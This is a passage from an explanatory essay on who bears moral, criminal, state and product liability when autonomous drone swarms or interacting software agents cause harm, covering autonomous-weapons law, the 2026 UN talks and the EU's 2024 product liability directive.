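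Oktenli also summarises a 2022 study by Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, which gives four reasons why accountability for autonomous weapons is difficult: it is unsettled how the law applies, some software is unpredictable, many people are involved, and a commander may not be able to foresee how the system will behave when she commits to using it. Oktenli regards only the last as partly an engineering problem, so better drones would not remove the difficulty.

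### Blaming the commander for the risk

One reply is that the commander is to blame because she chose a weapon she could not fully predict. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator of such a weapon may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike. A commander who knows this and uses the weapon anyway has accepted the risk. If she never asked how the drones share readings, her ignorance is probably negligent and would fail Thompson's test.

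This reply is convincing when the commander was reckless. If the error rate had been one mission in five, or the area had been full of buses, sending the swarm would have been wrong even if it had happened to hit only launchers.

It works less well when the risk was reasonable. If the only alternative was artillery, which would have hit civilians in one mission out of 50, the commander reduced the danger by three-quarters by choosing the drones. It would be odd to blame her for that choice, yet twelve people are still dead. Sparrow could also point to a second commander who launched an identical swarm on the same information and hit only launchers. Both took the same risk, so if blame depends on the choice, they deserve the same amount, and the first commander is blamed for the risk rather than for the deaths on the bus.

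### Responsibility held jointly

Seumas Miller, who discusses autonomous weapons in *Shooting to Kill* (2016), understands collective responsibility as something individuals hold jointly. The engineers, testers, intelligence officers and commander all contributed to one project. None could have carried out the attack alone, but each knew what the others' work was for. On this view, the group had enough control together, so it would be a mistake to search for one person who had enough alone. This challenges steps 2 and 3 of the argument, which consider each candidate separately.

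The main objection is that joint responsibility is clearest when people share an aim, as bank robbers do. The aim here was to destroy launchers, and nobody wanted to attack a bus. Miller can answer that people may also be jointly responsible for failing to prevent a harm they should have foreseen. This applies to the attack on the bus if the staff could have required a second drone to check each mark and no one proposed it. But if they had taken every reasonable precaution, it is hard to see what failure they share.

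Christian List and Philip Pettit go further in *Group Agency* (2011) and argue that an organisation can itself be responsible, separately from its members. An army fits their account better than a swarm does, because it can consider evidence, understand that it has done wrong and change its rules, whereas the five drones only exchange data. But punishing an army mostly means taking money from taxpayers or restricting soldiers who had no part in the attack. Thompson would object that blaming the whole organisation lets the individuals who made poor decisions avoid scrutiny.

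### Agreeing in advance who will answer

An army could also assign responsibility before launch. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose that a high-ranking person accept responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does, even if nothing else connects that person to the harm. They call this "blank check" responsibility and treat it as a burden that comes with a prestigious office.

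Under such an agreement, the families would know who is responsible. The senior officer might also be more careful, because an officer who must answer for every wrong strike has a reason to ask how the drones share readings. Thompson's proposal for named overseers has the same advantage.

But agreeing to take the blame does not make a person blameworthy. A mother who offers to serve her son's prison sentence does not become guilty of his crime. The general can take on duties to explain, to resign and to fix the system, which are forms of accountability, but moral blame still depends on what the general did and knew. Armies might also give the role to someone too junior to change the design. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

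The agreement is therefore most useful if the role includes power over the weapon. An officer who has the test results and can refuse a software update or ground the swarm would have the control that Matthias found missing. If that officer then approves a rule that relies on one mark, there is an ordinary reason to blame the officer.

### Harms without a culprit

Some philosophers accept that the responsibility gap exists but doubt that it matters as much as Sparrow thinks. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that the crucial question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly. If the drones put civilians in less danger than the alternatives and meet a strict public standard of reliability, the remaining deaths may be nobody's fault. Setting that standard is a public duty, and governments are to blame if they set it too low.

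The bus passengers' families would still need help. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, argues in *War Torts* (2016) that states should answer for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons even when no one is criminally guilty. A state can compensate families without finding anyone guilty. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on the Iranian airliner, although the Navy had punished no one.

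That case also shows the problem with relying on compensation alone. The United States paid without admitting legal liability, so the families received money but no acknowledgement that anyone had wronged them. A rich state could treat such payments as a running cost. If one mission in 200 ended in a wrong strike that killed twelve people, and the state paid a hypothetical $200,000 per death, the payments would average $12,000 a mission, which may be less than the price of the drones. To give an army a strong reason to change the rule, payments would have to be much higher or come with a duty to explain and correct the fault.

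### Why the attack might not be a war crime

International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, applies to swarms as it does to any other weapon. Whether a person committed a crime depends largely on their state of mind.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), lists two war crimes that come close to the attack on the bus. One is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. The other is intentionally launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive compared with the military advantage expected. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge as the general mental element. A person must mean to cause a consequence or be aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. ICC judges have interpreted this awareness as requiring near certainty, so knowing that there is a risk is not enough.

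The commander meant to destroy launchers and expected a wrong strike in only 0.5% of missions. On those facts, she committed neither crime. The case that the programmers had the required intent is even weaker.

If a general approves a long campaign of 1,000 missions, the chance of at least one wrong strike rises to 1 − 0.995^1000, or 99.3%. The general can be almost certain that the swarm will kill civilians by mistake at some point. A prosecutor would probably fail here too, because expecting mistakes is not the same as directing an attack against civilians, and the second crime depends on what a person knew about a particular attack.

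Other courts may require less than the ICC does. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects war victims, "wilfully" making civilians the object of attack can be a serious violation and a crime. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilfully" includes recklessness but not mere negligence. A commander who sent the swarm over a busy road knowing that it regularly mistook buses for launchers might be guilty under that standard but not under the ICC's.

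### What a commander must prevent

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander can be guilty of crimes that she neither ordered nor wanted. The court must establish that:

- forces under her effective command and control committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction;
- she knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing it or about to;
- she failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures in her power to prevent or repress it, or to report it for investigation and prosecution;
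- the crime resulted from her failure to control the forces properly.

The phrase "should have known" covers a commander's ignorance of other people's crimes, so it may not apply to one who never asked how her swarm worked. In the bus case, there may have been no such crime. The ICC can try only human beings, so the drones cannot be guilty, and the soldiers involved may all have lacked the required intent.

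Suppose instead that an operator recognised the bus on a video feed and ordered the attack to continue. The operator would have committed a crime, and a commander who should have known about it and did nothing could be guilty under Article 28. The rule works well only when a swarm has guilty operators. Some lawyers have suggested treating autonomous weapons as a commander's subordinates, but that would extend a rule written for human forces, and criminal courts are supposed to read their statutes strictly.

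### Why the state may still be responsible

A different test applies to states. Under the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The articles set no general requirement that anyone intended the breach.

In the case of the bus, the attack is easy to attribute. Soldiers launched the drones, and an army is an organ of its state, so the attack counts as the state's conduct. Nobody has to establish which drone made the mistake or which programmer trained it.

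It is harder to show that the state breached its duty. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are not civilian. Four of the five drones attacked because of a mark they had not checked. If another drone could have checked the target in ten seconds, the check was probably feasible, and a state that designed its swarm to skip it probably breached its duty. Each soldier followed the procedure, but that does not excuse the state, because the procedure was also the state's.

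The United States came close to acknowledging this difference after one of its aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken the hospital for a building the Taliban had seized. A US military investigation concluded that some of the personnel had failed to comply with the law of armed conflict but had not committed a war crime, because the errors were unintentional. Sixteen people faced administrative discipline, and none stood trial.

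The table shows how the result changes with what people knew and did before the attack on the bus.

| Facts | Individual war crime | Command responsibility | State responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator recognised the bus and ordered the attack anyway | Yes | Yes, if a superior should have known and failed to act | Yes |
| The commander knew the swarm often mistook buses for launchers | Unlikely at the ICC, possible elsewhere | No, unless a subordinate committed a crime | Probably |
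| The army left out a feasible check, with no intent to harm civilians | No | No | Probably |
| Everyone took all feasible precautions | No | No | Disputed |

The last row is disputed because lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake excuses a state that attacks civilians. If it does, the legal gap is narrower than the moral one but does not disappear.

A state responsible for the attack owes full reparation, which can include compensation, but the passengers' families would usually struggle to claim it themselves. Their own government would have to take up the case, and in 2012 the International Court of Justice confirmed that states are immune from lawsuits in each other's courts over their armed forces' conduct in war, even for grave violations. The families would also need evidence of what precautions were feasible, and the state that launched the drones would hold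 most of it.

### Reviewing the swarm before it flies

The state's duties begin before any attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A state party that never reviewed the swarm breached this duty, even if the drones harmed no one.

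It is hard to decide what counts as a new weapon. Suppose lawyers approved the drone two years ago, when each one flew alone, and the army then installs the shared map through a software update. The explosive, the airframe and the camera are the same, but the swarm can now attack something that four of its members never identified. The wider review that Oktenli proposes would catch this change, which a review of the drone alone would miss. He also wants commanders' legal advisers to understand the rule for combining readings, since a court will ask who decided and on what information.

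Article 36 has other limits. It binds only parties to the protocol, and the United States is not one, though it reviews new weapons under its own policy. Each state conducts its own review and has no duty to publish the result. A weapon that passes can still kill civilians by mistake, because the review only determines whether it can be used lawfully. A reviewer might approve the swarm for open desert but prohibit its use near roads. That restriction would make the commander's duty clearer, and it would be clearer that she was to blame if she ignored it.

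States disagree on how widely the duty to review weapons applies. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, told a UN meeting in March that weapons reviews are a legal obligation under Article 36. Türkiye, which has not joined the protocol, later said that each state should conduct reviews only in line with its own obligations, according to a United Nations transcript.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

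The meeting was part of talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its parties had asked a group of governmental experts to agree on elements of a possible instrument for lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years. It adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, although the chair had to stop the clock, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

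The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the result to states the following week. According to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the elements cover a description of these weapons, the application of humanitarian law, control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk, and responsibility and accountability.

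Neither that presentation nor the chair's recorded explanation of the description mentions swarms, but the wording can probably cover them. An earlier draft, the United Nations' *Rolling text* (2025), described such a weapon as "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". Under that draft, five drones that share a map could count as one combination. In the bus example, a requirement for human judgment would then apply to the group's decision as well as to each drone's.

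The chair also explained on 4 September that the description depends on what a system can do, not on its intended purpose. It includes a system that chooses its own targets within a category, such as all rocket launchers in an area, so it covers the swarm that hit the bus. He distinguished a category from a specific group of targets that personnel have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. A swarm that can attack only a group its operator has picked out may therefore fall outside the description, even though one of its drones could mistake a bus for part of the formation.

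Another open question is what the swarm may do with a new target. In a statement on the chair's draft, Human Rights Watch (2026) supported the ability to deactivate a system and assurances that only a human can change its target and mission parameters. Drones 2 to 5 were searching elsewhere when drone 1's mark drew them to the bus, so a strict version of that rule might have prevented four of the five attacks. Türkiye said it understands the draft to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has already authorised. Under that reading, if the authorised mission was to destroy any launcher in the area, the drones could have changed course without further human approval.

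Some of the deletions would also affect an investigation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had welcomed a July draft that required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Human Rights Watch reports that the final text omits all four terms, and attributes the weakening to certain states, including Russia and the United States. Without a traceability requirement, a state could comply with the elements and still be unable to show that the error began with drone 1. According to the chair's summary, the final text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

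### The dispute over a binding treaty

Russia and the United States are among the states that oppose a new binding instrument because they consider existing law sufficient, according to ThePrint. Russia told the September meeting that humanitarian law already applies in full, that each state should choose its own methods of human control, and that these weapons have advantages that can reduce harm. Türkiye also wanted to protect research and industry, and to avoid any duty to share source code or training data. The argument that existing law is sufficient is reasonable in the case of the bus, because the duty to verify targets already exists and the swarm's designers probably breached it.

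The states that want a treaty reply that general duties leave too much to interpretation. Austria argued that without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way.

Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (March 2026) argues that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. This claim fits individuals but is too strong for states, which can be responsible without such control. A binding rule that a person must confirm each target would also make it easier to hold someone to account, because that person's decision could be examined.

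By September, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules. Human Rights Watch notes that 70 of them are parties to the convention, a majority of its 128 members. But the parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block the start of negotiations.

The parties met again in Geneva for a review conference from 16 to 20 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Around 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, Khaama Press reports. Early on 21 November, the conference agreed on a compromise. The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and will recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews.

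Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. Both are right, because the experts must now produce an instrument and not just a list of elements, but any state that opposed a binding text in November can still block one in 2028.

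Supporters could move the negotiations to another forum, such as the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. Russia has said that discussing the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. A treaty made without the main military powers could be stricter, but it would bind only the states that joined it. If the state whose army launched the five drones had not joined, the passengers' families would still have to rely on existing law.

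## Who pays when products from several makers interact

When products from several companies together injure someone, the European Union's new product liability rules let the injured person claim the whole loss from any company whose defective product contributed, without having to show that anyone was careless. The rules treat software as a product, but they do not cover purely financial losses, which software agents may cause far more often than injuries.

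Suppose a delivery drone from maker A is flying over a town. A drone from maker B, 60 metres away, reports that it is five metres in front of A's drone. Company C's coordination service passes the report on. A's drone swerves, clips a roof and falls on a pedestrian. Her medical bills and lost wages come to €60,000, and a court would award her another €30,000 for pain. A, B and C are all based in the EU, and a parcel company operates A's drone.

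### Which law applies

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original wording covered only products that reached the market after 9 December, and the old rules covered only those sold before that day, so neither would have applied to a drone that went on sale on 9 December. A correction in May 2026 brought such products under the new directive.

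Whether the old or new rules apply depends on when the product reached the market, not when the accident happened. If A's drone went on sale in 2027 and B's in 2025, the pedestrian would rely on the new rules against A and the old ones against B. An update brings an older drone under the new rules only if it modifies the drone substantially, for example by changing its purpose in a way its maker had not foreseen and making it more dangerous.

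Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before that deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps and five with no known progress. Germany published its new act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). In a country that misses the deadline, the pedestrian generally could not enforce the directive against a private company. She would have to ask the court to interpret the older national law in line with the directive, or sue the state for the delay.

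### Drones, software and services as products

The pedestrian qualifies under Article 5 because she is a natural person, and under Article 6 because she suffered an injury. Her lost wages count because they result from the injury. National law determines whether she can claim for pain.

Article 4 defines products as all movable things, including software, so both drones qualify. C's service can fall under the directive in two ways. It may be a product itself, because software counts even if customers only use it over a network, according to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open the adopted text, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It may also be a "related service", one that a product needs for at least one of its functions. A related service counts as a component of A's drone if A supplied it or consented to the connection. A would then be liable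 for defects in C's service as well as in its own drone. Under recital 18, however, A does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible or by recommending a brand.

C would probably reply that it only passed on information, which is not a product under recital 13. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in a 2021 case about a newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. It held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The pedestrian has a good answer, which is that her complaint is about software that failed to reject an absurd position. The recitals also give the supply of traffic data to a navigation system as an example of a related service.

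Her lawyer could go further and argue that B's drone is a component of A's, which would make A liable for B's defects too. Article 4 defines a component as any item connected with a product, so B's drone might qualify if A agreed to connect its drones with B's. That seems broader than the legislators intended, but the definition does not rule it out.

### What each company can argue

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider how other products, including connected ones, can foreseeably affect the product.

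| Company | Why its product may be defective | Its best argument |
|---|---|---|
| A | The drone swerved because of one unchecked report | With a collision apparently a second away, swerving at once was the safest response |
| B | The drone sent a false position without a warning that it might be inaccurate | No positioning system is perfect, so other drones must tolerate errors |
| C | The service passed on a position that B's drone could not have reached | The service shares positions and was never meant to check them |

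A's argument is serious, because a drone that pauses to check every warning will sometimes hit a real obstacle. The argument would fail if a camera already on board could have shown in time that the air ahead was empty. C's argument looks weaker, because if B's drone had reported its true position one second earlier, the new report implied a speed of almost 200 kilometres an hour, which a simple check would have rejected. Under Article 7, courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. Any advertisement in which C promised to prevent collisions may therefore count against it.

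Makers can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. Article 11 removes that defence if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within the maker's control. If an update eight months after the sale made B's drone misreport its position, B is still liable. If B had sent out a fix and the drone's owner had ignored it, B would have a good defence, and the pedestrian would have to sue the owner for negligence under national law.

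None of the three can avoid liability by blaming an outsider. If a hacker exploited a weakness in B's drone, B is still liable to the pedestrian for the full amount under Article 13. A maker also remains liable under recital 32 if it designed a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Matthias's argument that nobody is to blame for what a learning machine does therefore gives the machine's maker little protection from having to pay.

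A maker has a defence if even the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence and Germany will keep it. The defence would be hard to use here, because computer scientists have been writing since at least 1982 about units that send false messages.

### What the pedestrian must still prove

Article 10 requires the pedestrian to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. She can easily prove the damage, but she needs the companies' records to prove the other two, and at first she may know only the company whose name is on the wrecked machine.

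Article 9 requires the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within proportionate limits, once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible. Testimony from a witness who saw the drone swerve when nothing was in its way might be enough. The court may even require A to create a document, such as a readable timeline from its logs. She should be able to identify B and C from that timeline, and the three-year limit for suing them does not start until she knows, or should know, who they are.

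The directive does not regulate disclosure by companies outside the lawsuit, so she may have to sue B and C to get their logs. If she then loses against one of them, she may have to pay its legal costs. Germany's act lets courts order disclosure from outsiders such as software providers. *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (Bundestag, 2026) reports that the law professor Gerhard Wagner doubted at a hearing whether a national parliament had the power to introduce such a rule.

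Article 10 also lets the court presume some of what she has to prove, unless the defendant can rebut it:

- The court presumes a defect if the defendant withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned.
- Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if that kind of defect typically causes that kind of damage.
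- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely.

A product that lacks legally required logging counts as breaking a safety rule, so a company cannot rely on poor records to protect itself. The pedestrian also does not have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is excessively difficult.

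These rules help less when it is unclear which company's product failed. Suppose the logs leave two equally probable explanations for the false position: B's receiver failed, or C's software mixed up two drones. If the court reads "likely" as more than 50%, the claimant cannot establish either defect under these rules. Tools for tracing errors may not identify the source either. A is easier to sue because its drone accepted the report without checking it, whichever company produced the error.

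### Two hunters and one shot

American courts have dealt with victims who cannot tell which of several people harmed them. In *Summers v. Tice*, decided by California's Supreme Court in 1948, two hunters fired at a quail toward a third hunter, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Both shooters had been negligent, but the injured man could not prove whose pellet it was. The court required each shooter to prove that he had not caused the injury. Neither could, so the court held both liable for all of it.

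The pedestrian could use this rule if both B and C had been negligent and only one of them had produced the false position. It would not help her if only one of them had done anything wrong. German law has a similar rule with a similar limit.

An older California case fits her situation better. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. He had been unconscious and could not say who had hurt him, so the court required everyone who had been in charge of him to explain what had happened. The pedestrian knows just as little about the messages between the drones. But a court might hesitate to treat three companies on one network like a surgical team working together in one room.

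In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court divided liability by market share among makers of a drug that had injured patients' daughters, because nobody could trace which company had made the pills each mother took. That approach works for interchangeable pills, but it makes little sense for two drones and a coordination service, each of which could have contributed to the harm in a different way.

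### One full payment and three shares

If A, B and C are all liable for the same damage, Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable, so the pedestrian can claim the full €90,000 from any of them. A company that pays can then use its right of recourse to recover the others' shares, which national law determines. Suppose a court assigns 50% to B, 30% to C and 20% to A.

| Situation | Pedestrian receives | A pays | B pays | C pays |
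|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three can pay | €90,000 | €18,000 | €45,000 | €27,000 |
| B is bankrupt | €90,000 | €36,000 | €0 | €54,000 |
| B and C are bankrupt | €90,000 | €90,000 | €0 | €0 |
| B is bankrupt, and each company owes only its own share | €45,000 | €18,000 | €0 | €27,000 |

In the second row, I assume that A and C divide B's share in proportion to their own. Joint liability moves the risk of a bankruptcy from the victim to the other companies, and I think it is better for them to bear it. The pedestrian was only walking down a street, whereas A chose to connect its drones to C's network, could have asked who else was on it, and can spread the cost over thousands of sales.

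A minor contributor can still face a large bill, such as A's €90,000 for a 20% share. Careful companies with plenty of money might stay out of a network that also admits careless companies with none, because they could face similar bills. If a law also required A's drone to accept messages from every other drone, A could not choose its partners, and the case for making it pay their shares would be weaker.

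California has had a compromise since 1986. Companies whose separate products contribute to an injury are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each owes only its own share of the compensation for pain. If only A could pay, it would owe the full €60,000 for economic losses plus 20% of the €30,000 for pain, or €66,000. The EU directive has no such compromise and no minimum share, but a company owes nothing under it if its product had no defect, however much that product contributed to the injury.

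A can also lose its right of recourse. If C is a small company whose software A built into its drone, the two can agree by contract that A will not reclaim C's share. The pedestrian still receives full compensation, but A pays 50% of the loss instead of 20%.

### When software agents cause only financial loss

Suppose a furniture maker who works alone needs 500 machine parts. A price-data company's agent misreads a supplier's price as €12 instead of €21. A broker's agent recommends the supplier on that basis, and a purchasing service's agent places a binding order at the listed price. The furniture maker pays €10,500 when another supplier would have charged €7,500, so the error costs her €3,000.

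All three agents are software, at least one may be defective, and the furniture maker is a natural person. But Article 6 covers only death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data not used professionally, and recital 24 excludes purely financial loss. If the agents had wiped her family photographs, she could have claimed the cost of restoring them.

One reason for this limit is that a single wrong price can mislead thousands of buyers, whose combined losses could be vastly larger than the fee for providing that price. Another is that one person's financial loss is often another's gain. Here, the furniture maker lost money, but the supplier made a sale that would otherwise have gone to a cheaper rival.

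The furniture maker's best claim is under her contract with the purchasing service. She has to show that the service promised a correct price, or at least reasonable care in finding one. The service could then claim from the broker, and the broker from the price-data company. But each contract may limit what the seller has to pay. If every limit is €500, she bears €2,500 of the loss herself, and the company that misread the price pays no more than €500.

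Contract law can also hold people to deals their software made. In April 2017, Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, changed some passwords and accidentally cut its own program off from outside prices. As a result, its software wrongly treated some customers' accounts as short of funds and forced those customers to buy ether at whatever price was on offer. The offers came from a program belonging to B2C2, a trading firm, and used its fallback price of about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that the cancellation broke its contract with B2C2. Because a program has no knowledge or beliefs, the judges considered what B2C2's programmer had known and believed when he wrote the fallback price.

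The furniture maker could sue the price-data company in negligence without having a contract with it, but in many countries negligence law gives little protection against purely financial loss. English law usually requires that the company took on responsibility towards her, which is hard to show if it never knew she existed. Germany's main negligence provision protects life, health and property but not purely financial interests, while French law allows claims for financial loss more readily.

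In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made such claims easier to prove. Courts could have presumed a causal link in some cases and ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports that the Commission cited "no foreseeable agreement" among member states when it announced the likely withdrawal. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025. Because the directive dealt with proof, it would have helped the furniture maker most in countries that already compensate her kind of loss, and it probably would not have given her a claim in countries that do not.

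### Who can prevent which error

Joint liability encourages caution only if the companies that pay can reduce the risk. Reid and colleagues sort groups of software agents by the rules that all members share, and the same division works for drones. One organisation may govern every agent, several organisations may connect their agents under agreed rules, or agents may interact on the open internet with no common authority.

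The drones belong to the second group. B can make its drone detect a bad position fix, and A can limit how sharply its drone reacts to one report. Only C sees every position and can set conditions for joining, such as requiring an accuracy estimate in each message. If C could have stopped the error at the lowest cost, there is a good case for making it bear more than 30% of the loss.

The purchasing agents may belong to the third group, where each company controls only its own agent and depends on voluntary standards for the others. A company can also end up in this group without noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that a service built for human customers changes when a customer sends an agent instead.

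They recommend that agents exchange data in a fixed format instead of free text. A message about a price would have to include, for example, the currency, the date and a link to the source. This would catch a missing currency but not a wrong price of €12 entered in the correct field. The purchasing service could prevent the loss by checking the price at the link before it orders. It has the most reason to do so because it has the contract with the furniture maker.

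### Contracts and insurance

Contracts between the companies can settle in advance who provides safety updates, who keeps which logs and who reimburses whom. Reed Smith advises companies to agree on access to the information they would need to defend a claim, and A would want this access from B and C. But Article 15 prevents any contract from reducing what the companies owe the pedestrian.

Insurance can turn A's possible €90,000 bill into a yearly premium, but it works best when accidents are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 drones, each with a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will very rarely see more than 20. If the only risk is a fault in C's service that brings down every drone at once, the average is still ten claims a year, but the insurer gets all 1,000 claims in one year out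 of a hundred. It would then have to hold far more money in reserve, charge more or exclude such failures.

The directive does not require makers to buy insurance. A&O Shearman reports that the Bundestag has asked the German government to consider a privately funded compensation scheme and compulsory insurance for the EU representatives of foreign makers. The request is not binding. Without such a scheme, the pedestrian would recover nothing if the companies were bankrupt and uninsured, even though they are jointly liable.

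In Germany she might not need to sue the makers. The operator of an aircraft, including a drone, is liable there for injuries on the ground even if it did nothing wrong, and must carry insurance. The parcel company's insurer would pay her first, up to a legal limit. Under Article 5, an insurer that has taken over her rights can claim from A, B and C, and the insurer can afford engineers to read the makers' logs.
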